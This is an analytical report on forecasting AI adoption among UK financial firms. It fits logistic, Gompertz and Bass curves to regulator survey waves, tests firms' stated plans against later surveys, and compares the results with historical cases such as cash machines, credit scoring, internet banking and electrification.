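If p is zero, the Bass curve is a logistic curve with b equal to q. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted the Bass model to home solar installations and found a p consistent with zero. The Bass model also needs a launch date, which is hard to name for AI in banking. That brings the number of unknowns to four, and the UK has only three usable waves.

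The Gompertz curve is lopsided:

share(t) = K × exp(−exp(−c(t − t0)))

The Gompertz curve has a growth rate c and rises fastest at time t0, when adoption has reached about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. It then approaches the ceiling more slowly, so it suits a technology that spreads quickly at first but takes a long time to reach the last adopters.

### The UK figures with the ceiling fixed at 100%

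The simplest fit assumes that every firm will eventually use AI (K = 100%). Under the logistic formula, ln(share / (1 − share)), the logarithm of the odds that a firm uses AI, then rises in a straight line with slope b. The three UK shares give 0.32, 1.10 and 1.82. The steps between them, 0.78 and 0.72, are nearly equal, so a straight line fits well, with a slope of about 0.37 a year.

The fitted curve reaches its halfway point in 2021 and 95% around 2029. It takes about 12 years to climb from 10% to 90%, from 2015 to 2027. The curve passes within half a percentage point of all three survey figures.

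The logistic curve's close fit doesn't establish that it is the right curve, because a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling also fits and reaches 95% only a few months later. The two curves differ in their estimates for past years, and nobody has comparable data from then to check them against. For 2019, the logistic gives 31% and the Gompertz 24%.

The regulators measured 67% in 2019, and a logistic curve fits poorly once that figure is included, because the curve can only rise and the series falls from 67% to 58% before rising again. The best logistic through all four points has a growth rate of only 0.16, misses the 2022 figure by 12 points and reaches 95% around 2035, about six years later than the fit without the doubtful 2019 wave.

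There is good reason to leave out 2019, since many of that year's "users" were probably still experimenting. Maier and Scherer made a similar choice when forecasting electric cars in Germany, dropping everything before July 2020 because the pace of adoption visibly changed around then. But they had more than 20 quarterly counts left, while the UK series has three biennial ones, so the choice to drop one largely determines the forecast.

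The other weak point is the change of question between 2022 and 2024. If the new wording added seven points, as the US Census Bureau's did, the comparable figure for 2022 would be 65%. The growth rate would then be 0.30, the climb from 10% to 90% would take nearly 15 years, and the 95% mark would move by about a year, to about 2030. The forecast is fairly robust to a seven-point error in one wave, but mostly because the ceiling is assumed to be fixed.

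### The UK figures with the ceiling left free

A forecaster who wants the data to reveal the ceiling has to estimate K along with b and t0. Three evenly spaced waves, with shares y1, y2 and y3, are just enough, because there is then an exact formula:

K = (2·y1·y2·y3 − y2²·(y1 + y3)) / (y1·y3 − y2²)

In a logistic curve with ceiling K, 1/share equals 1/K plus a term that shrinks by the same factor in every equal interval. With three equally spaced waves, the middle wave's excess over 1/K is therefore the geometric mean of the other two, and solving for K gives K = [2y₁y₂y₃ − y₂²(y₁ + y₃)] / (y₁y₃ − y₂²), where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the shares in order. With shares of 58%, 75% and 86%, the numerator is −61,800 and the denominator is −637, so K is about 97%.

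This curve passes exactly through all three points, but that is not evidence that it is right, because a curve with three unknowns can fit almost any three rising figures. The useful test is to see how much the result changes when the figures change slightly.

| Change to the UK figures | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 2026 share is 84% | 90% |
| 2026 share is 88% | 107% |
| 2026 share is 81% or 91%, the ends of its margin of error | 83% or 134% |
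| 2022 share is 65%, allowing for the change of question | 311% |
| None, but a Gompertz curve replaces the logistic | 100.5% |

Two percentage points in the 2026 wave is about four of the 196 firms. If four non-users had replied in place of four users, the forecast would have changed from near-universal adoption to one firm in ten never adopting AI. The published shares are also rounded to whole numbers, and fitting the unrounded shares could give a ceiling anywhere from 93% to 104%.

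Ceilings above 100% are impossible, which is a sign that the data contain very little information about K. If firms that use AI keep using it, the ceiling for these firms should lie between 86% and 100%. The uncertainty in the fit is wider than that range, so fitting the curve adds no information about the ceiling.

### What research finds about ceilings

Marketing researchers have also met this problem. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model for 12 innovations as each new observation arrived. The estimated adoption ceiling was often close to the last observation. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%.

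They then simulated adoption from a Bass model whose true ceiling they knew. The same drift appeared, so it doesn't come only from using the wrong model. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. The error was larger when the data were noisier, there were fewer points, or adoption was further from its ceiling. They attributed the drift to having too little data for the number of parameters, and more flexible models with extra parameters made it worse.

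According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs flatten the S-curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and larger errors in the data make this worse. The review recommends trying several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling. That is sensible for a technology at 10% adoption, but for one already at 86% it leads back to a ceiling of 100%.

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the true curve. If late adopters come in more slowly than the Bass model predicts, estimates of the ceiling start too high and fall as data come in. This could well happen in finance, with small firms adopting years after the big banks.

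Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that data from before a curve's halfway point give a good estimate of its growth rate but a poor one of its ceiling, and that the reverse is true of data from after it. In one test, they took five points leading up to the halfway mark of a curve with a ceiling of 1, added modest noise, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, but individual estimates still varied widely.

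On this reasoning the UK series is fairly well placed, because all three figures are above 50% and so are past the midpoint of any logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% or less. But three figures are few, and these are noisy.

Sandberg and colleagues also point out that if early and late adopters are different kinds of firm, the early data contain no information about the late ones. In one of their simulations, an infection spread through two groups with different immunity, and two quite different epidemics had the same curve for 18 days before diverging sharply. A survey answered mostly by large banks and insurers has the same weakness, since their path to 95% adoption doesn't show what a small credit broker will do.

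Choosing between curves is also hard. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models recommended in the literature. They generated artificial data from known curves and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which curve had produced the data. In their 2006 review of 25 years of diffusion research, *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, they found that few questions had been finally resolved.

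*Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that the fit is too uncertain to use early on, when a forecast would be most valuable, and that by the time the fit is good, most of the adoption has already happened. UK finance has nearly reached that later stage for "any AI".

### Curves that researchers have fitted to AI

Few researchers have fitted such curves to AI adoption, and their results differ greatly. In the most direct attempt, *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine annual figures from McKinsey's survey of companies, covering 2017 to 2025, and got a growth rate of 0.25. The curve explained 70% of the variation, which is poor for a series that mostly rises, and they concluded that AI adoption had not followed a clean S-curve in those years. A fit to AI's share of US job adverts explained only 39%.

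For their own forecast, they assumed a rate of 0.85 for the San Francisco area, between the McKinsey fit and the much steeper rate implied by a projection from the consultancy Gartner.

| Source of the growth rate | b per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US job adverts, fitted | 0.13 | 34 |
| McKinsey survey of companies, fitted | 0.25 | 18 |
| UK finance surveys, ceiling fixed at 100% | 0.37 | 12 |
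| San Francisco, assumed by Gupta and Kumar | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gartner projection for agents in business software | 2.1 | 2 |

These series measure different things, so their rates needn't agree. But a forecaster who needs a growth rate "for AI" can find support for anything from two years to 34. The choice can change a forecast greatly. When Gupta and Kumar varied the San Francisco rate from 0.40 to 1.20, the share of occupations that crossed their threshold for moderate risk by 2027 rose from 2.5% to 87%.

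In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and other OECD economists used past technologies as scenarios for AI instead of fitting a curve. Electricity was the slow scenario, computers and the internet the medium one, and mobile phones the fast one. In these scenarios, 30% to about 60% of businesses in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany would be using AI in 2034. The figures are much lower than the regulators' 86% because they count only regular use in core business functions, across all industries. The UK starting point was an estimate because the official British figures weren't comparable with the other countries'.

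### A new kind of AI starts a new curve

All these fits assume that the technology being adopted stays the same. Hybrid seed improved over the years, but a farmer in 1955 was still deciding whether to plant hybrid seed. For bank staff answering the 2022 survey, AI meant fraud models, and in 2026 it also meant chatbots and agents.

On the threshold account, a better or cheaper product raises the ceiling directly, because it brings in firms for which the old one wasn't worth buying. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the error of fitting one logistic to a technology that keeps gaining abilities "low ceiling bias", and replaces the single curve with three overlapping ones, for older machine learning, for generative and agentic AI, and for autonomous systems. A moving ceiling also makes the drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found harder to interpret, because an estimate that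 rises with every wave may reflect a biased fit or a real rise in the ceiling.

A single logistic curve can fit the combined adoption of two technologies even when only one of them is spreading. Suppose the share of firms using predictive models was 58% in 2022 and stayed there, while generative AI spread from no firms in 2022 to 40% in 2024 and 67% in 2026, regardless of whether a firm had predictive models. The share using either kind would be 58%, then 75%, then 86%. These are exactly the UK figures, and a single logistic curve fits them within half a point. In reality, large firms tend to adopt both, so the actual mixture must be different, but the totals can't rule out a similar pattern.

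John Norton and Frank Bass published a model for successive generations of a product in 1987. Langrené and colleagues set out its equations, in which each generation has its own Bass curve and takes customers from the one before. The model works for products that replace their predecessors. But a bank that buys an AI agent keeps its fraud model, and it counts as one AI user with or without the agent. A newer kind of AI can therefore raise the "any AI" figure only by bringing in firms that had none. Once nearly every firm uses some AI, the figure can hardly rise, however widely a new technology spreads.

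UK finance is close to that point. But DIGIT reported that only 2% of the firms that completed the full 2026 questionnaire, or two firms, had broadly autonomous agents. If that 2% is the bottom of a new S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, half of these firms would have such agents after about ten years at the UK growth rate of 0.37, after fewer than five at 0.85, and after two at 2.1. The slowest rate is hard to defend given how fast AI has been improving, but two firms are too few to show which of the other rates is right. The share of firms using any AI could therefore level off in the same few years that autonomous agents spread quickly, and a regulator that tracked only that share would conclude that the change was over.

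Something similar has happened inside a single company. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) follows 1,200 office workers at a large American firm over 18 months, as an AI document tool changed from a separate chat window to part of their normal software and then to an agent. Weekly use dipped along the way. A single logistic or Bass curve can't dip, and both had typical errors more than four times as large as those of a two-component model. This is one tool at one firm, but the result suggests that depth of adoption may fit an S-curve even less well than breadth does.

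### What would improve the forecasts, and at what cost

Surveying the same firms in every wave would be the most useful change, because shifts in the mix of respondents are large enough on their own to ruin an estimate of the adoption ceiling. Even with a fixed panel of 196 firms, one firm changing its answer in the last wave would move the fitted ceiling by about two points.

A panel would also take years to produce a trend. If the UK regulators started one in 2028 and surveyed every two years, they would not have three waves until 2032. By then, whether a firm uses any AI would probably be of little interest, so the panel would need to ask about agents and high-materiality uses from the start. It would have to be compulsory, or the laggards would drop out, and the regulators would need to add new firms regularly to include start-ups founded after 2028. An easier first step, using data that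 already exist, is to match the firms that answered in both 2024 and 2026 and publish how many changed their answers. That group may be small and dominated by large banks.

Firm-by-firm records would also allow better models than a curve fitted to totals. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to total installations, and the model missed later figures by 47% on average because the data came from too early in the curve. A model of each household's decision, including the option to wait for a better deal, missed by 16%. Regulators know far more about each bank than the solar researchers knew about each household. But the bank records are confidential, so only the supervisor could run such a model, and outsiders would have to take its results on trust.

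A second remedy is to set the ceiling from outside the data. Maier and Scherer did this for electric cars. Their method could not reliably estimate the ceiling that early, so they fixed it at 41 million, assuming that most private cars in Germany will eventually be electric. After they had updated the model with several years of data, other ceilings gave similar forecasts for the period they cared about.

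The same is true of the UK finance figures. Curves with three different ceilings all pass within two points of the three shares:

| Ceiling set at | Growth rate b | Forecast for 2028 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.62 | 89% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.45 | 91% | 93% |
| 100% | 0.37 | 93% | 97% |

The choice of ceiling hardly affects the 2028 forecast, so about 90% is reasonable whatever one believes about the laggards. But a 2028 survey with 196 answers would have a margin of error of around four points even if the regulators chose the firms at random, which is too wide to distinguish reliably between the three ceilings. Once the ceiling is fixed, the forecast can't be used to estimate where adoption will stop. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as why the non-users hold out. Firms' plans are risky evidence, because users and planners together made up 85% of respondents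 in 2024 and the share using AI in 2026 is already higher.

The last remedy is to publish a range instead of the single date people now publish. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, and counting only the sampling error of random samples the size of the UK ones, adoption could reach 95% anywhere between mid-2027 and mid-2032. If the ceiling is below 95%, adoption never reaches that level. Averaging several kinds of curve, as Meade and Islam suggest, is better than relying on one, but it doesn't narrow the range much.

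Ranges can still mislead by being too narrow. Maier and Scherer tested a method that treated its fitted parameters as exact, and found that its intervals were far too tight and shifted drastically when new data arrived. Their own method started from the growth rates of earlier products and included the uncertainty about those rates in the forecast, so its intervals were wide at first and narrower later. One unusual latest figure could still throw the forecast off, and they advised waiting for more data before trusting an update that included one. For a survey that runs every two years, that means waiting two years, and officials who have to draft rules or hire specialists in the meantime will probably use the latest figure anyway.

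## Firms' own forecasts compared with later surveys

A fitted curve extends what firms have already done, but the UK regulators also asked firms what they expected to do, usually over the next three years. Later surveys provide a check on some of their answers. More firms took up AI than had planned to, while the typical firm using AI seems to have added fewer systems than expected. A change in which firms responded could explain both gaps.

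| Wave | What firms expected | Due | What the next wave showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Median firm's two business areas with live machine learning to more than double | 2022 | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | 58% using AI and 14% planning to, or 72% | 2025 | 75% in 2024 |
| 2022 | Median number of applications to rise by over 3.5 times | 2025 | Median of nine in 2024 |
| 2024 | 75% using AI and 10% planning to, or 85% | 2027 | 86% in 2026 |
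| 2024 | Users with ten or fewer use cases to fall from 56% to 31% | 2027 | Almost half in 2026 |
| 2024 | Median number of use cases to rise from nine to 21 | 2027 | Probably just over ten in 2026 |

The 2022 and 2024 forecasts covered three years, but the next survey came after about two. Checking the forecasts against it means assuming that firms expected to change at a steady pace.

The 2019 forecast was for 2022, but it can't be tested against that year's survey because the regulators had switched from counting business areas per firm to counting applications. They broke down applications by business area across all firms, which doesn't show how many areas a typical firm covered. The Bank of England's 2022 report called the firms' new forecast "in line with the trend reported in the 2019 survey", but that compares one forecast with another.

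### More firms started than had planned to

Adding the firms that planned to use AI to those already using it gives forecasts of 72% for 2025 and 85% for 2027. In both cases, the share using AI had passed the forecast by the next survey, about a year early. If adoption had grown at a steady pace toward the forecasts, about 67% of firms would have been using AI in 2024 and 82% in 2026. The actual shares were eight and four points higher.

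Adding the two groups together assumes that every planner follows through and that no other firm starts. Neither is likely. If f is the fraction of planners that follow through and s is the fraction of firms without plans that start anyway, then:

new share = users + f × planners + s × firms without plans

For 2024 to 2026 this gives 86 = 75 + 10f + 15s. If every firm that planned to use AI started doing so, about 7% of the firms without plans must have started too. If only half the planners did, 40% of the firms without plans must have started. For 2022 to 2024 the equation is 75 = 58 + 14f + 28s, and the same two assumptions give 11% and 36%. Taken at face value, the totals imply that in both periods some firms without plans started using AI. The 15% of firms with no stated plans in 2024 was therefore a poor estimate of the share that would never adopt.

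If two thirds of the firms planning to use AI had started by the next wave, as a steady pace implies, then 27% of the firms without plans started in the first period and 29% in the second. Two similar rates from different sets of firms are weak evidence of a stable pattern, but they allow a rough forecast. About 14% of respondents did not use AI in 2026. At these rates, the share using AI would reach 90% in 2028 if none of those non-users had plans, and 95% if all of them did.

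A simple logistic curve would have forecast the 2026 figure more accurately than firms' plans did. The plans implied 82%, and the actual figure was 86%. A curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the 2022 and 2024 figures alone, would have forecast 87%.

The first of the two underestimates may not be real. The ten firms counted as planners in 2022 were already developing an application, so they were more likely to follow through than firms with only an intention. If the switch from "machine learning" to "AI" added seven points, as new wording did in the US Census Bureau's survey, the comparable figure for 2024 would be 68%, almost exactly what the plans implied. The second underestimate, of four points, is well within the eight or nine points by which random samples of these sizes could differ by chance.

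### How much a yes-or-no plan can reveal

Even when firms answer honestly about their plans, a wide range of outcomes is possible. The economist Charles Manski calculated in 1990 the most that can be learned from a yes-or-no question about intentions. Suppose each firm knows its own chance of starting to use AI within three years, and reports a plan if that chance is above 50%. On average, between 50% and 100% of the firms that report a plan will then start, along with between 0% and 50% of the others.

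For the 2024 wave, that adds between five and ten points for the firms planning to use AI, and up to 7.5 points for those without plans. The share using AI in 2027 could then be between 80% and about 93%. For the 2022 wave, the range for 2025 is 65% to 86%. The range is always half as wide as the share of firms that don't yet use AI, so firms' plans give a narrower forecast as adoption nears its ceiling, when forecasting the share of firms using AI matters least.

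The regulators could narrow the range by asking each firm for the probability that it will adopt AI. A firm with a 40% chance of adopting and a firm with no chance both answer "no" to the current question. If 20 firms each put their chance at 40%, a forecaster would expect about eight of them to adopt, but their answers to the current question would show 20 firms without plans.

Manski's range also depends on firms knowing what they will be able to buy. The regulators published the 2022 results on 11 October of that year, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, so no respondent could have planned for it. Forecasts of AI adoption are especially prone to this problem because the products change so much between survey waves.

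### The typical user added systems more slowly than planned

In 2024 the Bank of England reported that 56% of firms already using AI had ten or fewer use cases, and that these firms expected this share to fall to 31% within three years. They also expected the share with more than 50 use cases to grow from 10% to nearly a quarter. If these changes had happened at a steady pace, about 39% would have had ten or fewer use cases by 2026, and the median firm would have had about 17.

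In 2026 almost half of firms still had ten or fewer AI systems, according to Wraight. If "almost half" means 48%, the share fell by eight points, compared with the 17 points implied by firms' plans. The median would then be just over ten, so the typical firm would have added one or two systems instead of the expected eight.

This comparison works only if both percentages leave out firms with no AI, as the 2024 figure does. The regulators probably calculated the 2026 figure the same way, so firms probably did fall short of their forecast. But if it covers all 196 respondents, the 94 or so firms with "ten or fewer" include about 27 that have none. Removing them leaves 67 of 169 AI users, or 40%, almost exactly what firms had forecast.

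If the shortfall is real, it may have several causes. A firm can start using AI just by buying chatbot licences, but its twentieth system may need its own data, testing and approval. In 2024 firms named the safety, security and robustness of models as their largest constraint outside regulation, followed by a shortage of skilled staff. In 2026, 40% of respondents said information security and operational resilience were a major constraint on using third-party AI, and 34% said the same of limited transparency.

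Firms may also have replaced several planned tools with one. A bank that planned in 2024 to build separate systems for summarising contracts, drafting emails and searching its policies could have bought one assistant that does all three. It would then report fewer systems than it had forecast, even if its staff were using AI more than it expected.

A forecast for the typical firm is also of little use for estimating the total number of systems, because ten firms held 43% of all systems in 2026. A few large banks could have met or exceeded their plans while most other firms fell behind theirs, and the median would hardly have moved.

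### The missing starting point for the 2022 forecast

In 2022, firms expected the median number of applications to rise by over 3.5 times in three years. The phrase could mean over 3.5 or over 4.5 times as many applications, and the report's summary doesn't give the starting number.

The later figures allow a partial check. The median in 2024 was nine use cases, so if firms were on course and growing at a steady pace, the median in 2022 must have been about three. The report's charts show more than a thousand applications in the two most advanced stages of deployment, 79% of the total, and fewer than 400 in the earlier stages. That implies a total of about 1,300 to 1,900 applications, or an average of 25 to 37 at each of the 51 firms using or developing them. With an average that high, the median could be three only if a small number of firms held most of the applications.

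Insurers expected to add the most applications, forecasting a 163% rise in their median. If the overall median was to grow faster than that, many of the other firms probably started with very few applications. That is consistent with a median of about three but doesn't prove it. The 2024 count also used the wider definition of AI, which would have raised the median even if firms had built nothing new.

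### The sample could explain both results

Firms seem to have slightly underestimated how many of them would start using AI and overestimated how deeply they would use it. A change in who answered the surveys could explain both results.

If all 118 firms from 2024 had answered again in 2026 and kept exactly to the steady pace their plans implied, about 96 of them would be using AI, and about 38 of those would have ten or fewer systems. The other 78 respondents in 2026 would be new. To reach the published totals, 73 of them (94%) would have to use AI, and 43 of those users (59%) would need to have ten or fewer systems.

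Such newcomers are plausible because the 2026 survey was an open call, which AI users were probably more likely to answer. They would also have had about as many systems each as users reported in 2024. If fewer than 118 firms returned, there would be more newcomers, and they could be closer to the average.

Changes in the sample could equally have made the error look smaller than it was. If many small firms answered for the first time in 2026, they would probably have lowered the share using AI, and firms would have underestimated its spread by more than four points. The regulators could settle this by matching each firm's 2024 plans with its own 2026 answers. Even 40 matched firms would show roughly how many carried out their plans and how many started using AI without having planned to, which the totals don't show.

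The choice of respondent probably affects a firm's forecast even more than its report of current use. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, yet on average they predicted sizeable effects over the next three. Their own record doesn't support that forecast, although it may prove right because a technology's effects can accelerate. A firm with nine use cases that expects to have 21 likewise has no support for its forecast in its own record.

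Firms were better at forecasting the direction of change. In 2024 they expected third-party dependencies to be among the three risks that would grow most over three years, and by 2026 outside suppliers provided more than half of the systems that firms rated most important. In 2026, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

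### What the 2026 answers predict about agents

The newest forecasts cover a shorter period. In DIGIT's figures, 80% of full respondents had agents and another 14% planned to introduce them within 12 months. If all of those firms did so and no firm stopped using agents, the share would reach 94% by about July 2027.

The next survey will probably come too late to test that precisely. The regulators run it every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, a law firm's summary of their plans, so the next one should fall in 2028. By then, a firm that introduced agents six months late will look the same as one that introduced them on time. The regulators could avoid this by asking each firm for the month in which it first used an agent.

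The table shows which 2028 results would be hard to reconcile with the forecasts. It assumes that about 105 similar firms answer again, and allows for the sampling error expected from two random samples of that size.

| Use of agents | Share in 2026, including plans for the next 12 months | Result in 2028 that would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Any agents | 94% | Below about 86% |
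| Automated messages to customers | 34% | Below about 22% |
| Executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers | At most 9% for each | Above about 18% |

The forecast for customer messages is the most useful of these. Only 16% of firms had such agents in 2026, so reaching 34% would mean more than doubling the share in a year, and firms could fall well short. If they fall as far short as they seem to have done on the number of systems, the share would be about 25% in mid-2027. That is above the 22% threshold, so it would be hard to tell from the survey whether firms had fully met their plans or only half met them.

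In 2024, an additional 36% of respondents expected to use AI for customer support within three years, and an additional 31% expected to use it for fraud detection, which would raise fraud detection from 33% to 64%. The 2024 question about customer support included ordinary chatbots, so the 16% with customer-facing agents is not a measure of whether firms are on course. Repeating the 2024 question in 2028 would show whether they met the forecast, a year after the forecast period ended.

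Firms' own forecast for AI agents that make trades and payments is not a reliable upper limit. At least 91% of firms had no such agents and no plans for them, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how many of these firms change their minds. If one in ten did, the share of firms with such agents could double to about 18%. Between earlier survey waves, more than one in ten firms without plans to use AI seem to have started using it, although buying a chatbot is a much smaller step than letting software move money.

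JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Such a rule can last for years, but a firm can also drop it quickly, and rivals may then feel pressure to follow. A supervisor worried about many AI agents selling at once would get a better warning by asking the 20 or so largest trading firms each year whether they still have this rule than by relying on a forecast that 105 volunteers gave in July 2026.

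## Earlier technologies and the delay before productivity rises

Firms' plans and fitted curves extend only a few years ahead. Older technologies have finished spreading, so their histories can show how long a sector takes to approach its ceiling. Some also show the productivity lag, the delay between wide adoption of a technology and a measurable rise in output per worker. The closest precedents for AI in finance are cash machines, credit scoring and internet banking, because supervisors and researchers tracked how each spread among banks. Electricity and computers are more useful for studying the lag.

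### Cash machines came first to big banks

Research on cash machines mostly explains which banks moved first. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that a bank without the machines was more likely to install them in a given period if it was larger or if a few banks dominated its local market. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, found that banks with more branches also adopted sooner. A cash card is more useful to customers when it works in more places.

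British firms followed a similar pattern between 1972 and 1997. In *The Determinants of Technology Diffusion*, Gourlay and Pentecost (2002) found that the main influences on adoption were a firm's size, growth, profitability, what it had learned, and its expectations about prices. They found little sign that firms held back because many rivals already had machines, which would have lowered the ceiling on adoption if it had been common.

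Akhavein, Frame and White (2001), in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations*, found only three earlier statistical studies of how financial innovations spread. All three used the same cash machine data, which is a narrow base for generalising about banks.

### Credit scoring: two fast years, then a pause

Banks had long used credit scores for consumers but thought small businesses too varied to score until analysts found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment well. In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked the 200 largest US banking organisations whether they scored small-business loans and when they had started. Ninety-nine answered, and Akhavein and colleagues used 95 of the responses.

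Nine of the 95 banks (9%) scored these loans by the end of 1994, 18 by the end of 1995 and 46 (48%) by the end of 1996. That is a logistic growth rate of about 1.1 a year, three times the rate fitted to AI in UK finance. The surge followed the 1995 launch of Fair, Isaac and Company's first scoring model for small businesses, which let banks buy a model instead of building one (Berger, Cowan and Frame, 2009, *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending*).

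Growth then slowed abruptly. The share was 58% in June 1997 and 62% of a slightly larger group in January 1998. From those figures alone, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that use among large banks would level off at about 65%. By 2009 the vast majority of large banks apparently scored small-business loans, although Berger and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for this. A flat year or two in a survey of AI use could likewise be a pause before further growth.

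Among these large banks, the bigger ones again tended to start scoring sooner. The estimates from Akhavein and colleagues imply that a bank with twice the assets of another took about 13% less time to start, and that banks in the New York district took about 30% less, though both estimates are only weakly significant. The chief executive's education and length of service made no clear difference.

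Many small banks used credit scores but gave them little weight. In a 2005 survey for the US Small Business Administration, 46% of 299 banks with assets under $1 billion used credit scores for small-business loans of less than $50,000. Only 29 banks automatically approved or rejected applications based on the score. According to American Banker's *In Brief*, 6.5% of the banks that used scoring called it the most important factor in their decisions, and most ranked it fourth or fifth, behind cash flow, collateral and the owner's net worth.

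Credit scoring also took time to affect lending at small banks. Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001), in *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending*, linked scoring at large banks to an 8.4% increase in the share of small-business loans in their portfolios. Berger and colleagues found that small banks that used scoring also lent more, but only after a learning period. The quality of their loans did not change materially.

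### Internet banking, counted bank by bank

Internet banking has the best data, partly because the data did not depend on banks volunteering it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which are US banks with a federal charter. In August and September 1999, its examiners filled in a questionnaire about each of 2,535 national banks. A bank counted as offering internet banking only if customers could do business on its website, for example by checking a balance or applying for a loan. From 2003, all US banks had to report in their regular returns whether customers could do this.

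| Date | Banks covered | Share offering internet banking |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1998 | National banks | 6% |
| Autumn 1999 | National banks | 20% |
| July 2000 | National banks | 32% |
| End of 2000 | National banks | 37% |
| 2003 | All commercial banks | 53% |
| 2005 | All commercial banks | 70% |
| 2007 | All commercial banks | 82% |

Furst, Lang and Nolle give the 1999 figures in *Who Offers Internet Banking?* and the mid-1998 and end-of-2000 figures in *Internet banking in the U.S.* The OCC (2000) published the July 2000 count. Sullivan and Wang (2020) give the 2003 and 2007 shares in *Technology Diffusion*, and Wang gives the 2005 share in *Strategic Online-Banking Adoption*.

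From 2003 to 2007 the share of banks offering internet banking grew at a logistic rate of about 0.35 a year, assuming a ceiling of 100%. At that rate, the share takes 12 to 13 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The rate for AI in UK finance is almost the same, at 0.37. But the rate for internet banking from 1998 to 2000 was about 0.9, and a forecaster who extended it would have expected about 85% of banks to offer the service by mid-2003, when the actual share was 53%. The early counts covered only national banks, which were larger on average, but this explains little of the error, because the share across all banks and savings institutions was an estimated 18% at the end of 1999, close to the figure for national banks. Adoption spread quickly among large banks and then slowed, a lopsided pattern that a Gompertz curve describes. If AI follows the same path, the last 14% of UK firms will take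 longer to adopt it than a logistic curve suggests.

The OCC's counts also provide a cleaner test of firms' plans than the UK surveys do, because the OCC counted every bank both times. In autumn 1999, banks' plans implied that 45% would offer internet banking by the start of 2001. The actual share was 37%, so about two thirds of the planned increase happened on time. Among the smallest banks, with assets under $100 million, the plans implied 25% and the result was 20%. In the UK surveys, by contrast, more firms seemed to take up AI than had planned to. Since the OCC's shortfall did not come from a change in respondents, it strengthens the suspicion that some of the excess in the UK surveys did. The two technologies also differ, since a bank can buy chatbot licences much faster than it can build a secure website.

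In both countries, the share of firms with no plans to adopt was a poor guide to the ceiling on adoption. In 1999, 46% of national banks had no plans for internet banking, and at the end of 2000 the figure was still 45%. By 2007, only 18% of all commercial banks lacked it. If the share was similar among national banks, about three in five of those without plans had either adopted internet banking or disappeared, for instance by merging.

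Sullivan and Wang attribute late adoption to cost. A bank pays roughly the same to set up internet banking whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so large banks profit from it first. In 2003, 90.5% of single-state banks with deposits over $300 million offered it, compared with 10.5% of those with deposits under $25 million. They show that this threshold account of adoption produces a logistic curve if costs and benefits change steadily. Chatbots cost much less to start using, because suppliers charge by the user. A bank that wants AI to approve loans still has to test and document the model, which costs a small lender nearly as much as a large one.

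Offering internet banking was expensive at first for some small banks. Furst and colleagues compared established banks with assets under $100 million in 1999. Those without internet banking spent 64.5 cents on running costs for every dollar of revenue. The 50 that had started offering it within about the previous year spent 71.6 cents, and the 11 with longer experience spent 63.1 cents. The extra cost may therefore fade with experience, but the more experienced group is small, and its banks may have been better run to begin with.

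A bank offering a service also did not mean that its customers used it. In 1999 the banks that offered internet banking held 89% of national banks' assets and 84% of their small deposit accounts, but industry analysts estimated that only 5 million of the 93 million US households with a bank, or about one in 20, banked online.

Some labour savings became visible later. Between 1997 and 2007, the number of employees per million dollars of deposits at US banks fell from 0.44 to 0.24. Sullivan and Wang describe this as consistent with progress in information technology, including internet banking, but do not credit it to internet banking alone. Inflation exaggerates the fall by raising the dollar value of deposits.

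### Why factories waited for the electric motor to pay

Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that the whole economy uses but that raises productivity only after other changes. The economic historian Paul David described its spread in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the turn of the century electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920. Productivity growth in US manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

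Electricity took time to raise productivity partly because factory buildings had been designed for steam power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners placed machines close to the shaft, often on several floors, and the whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

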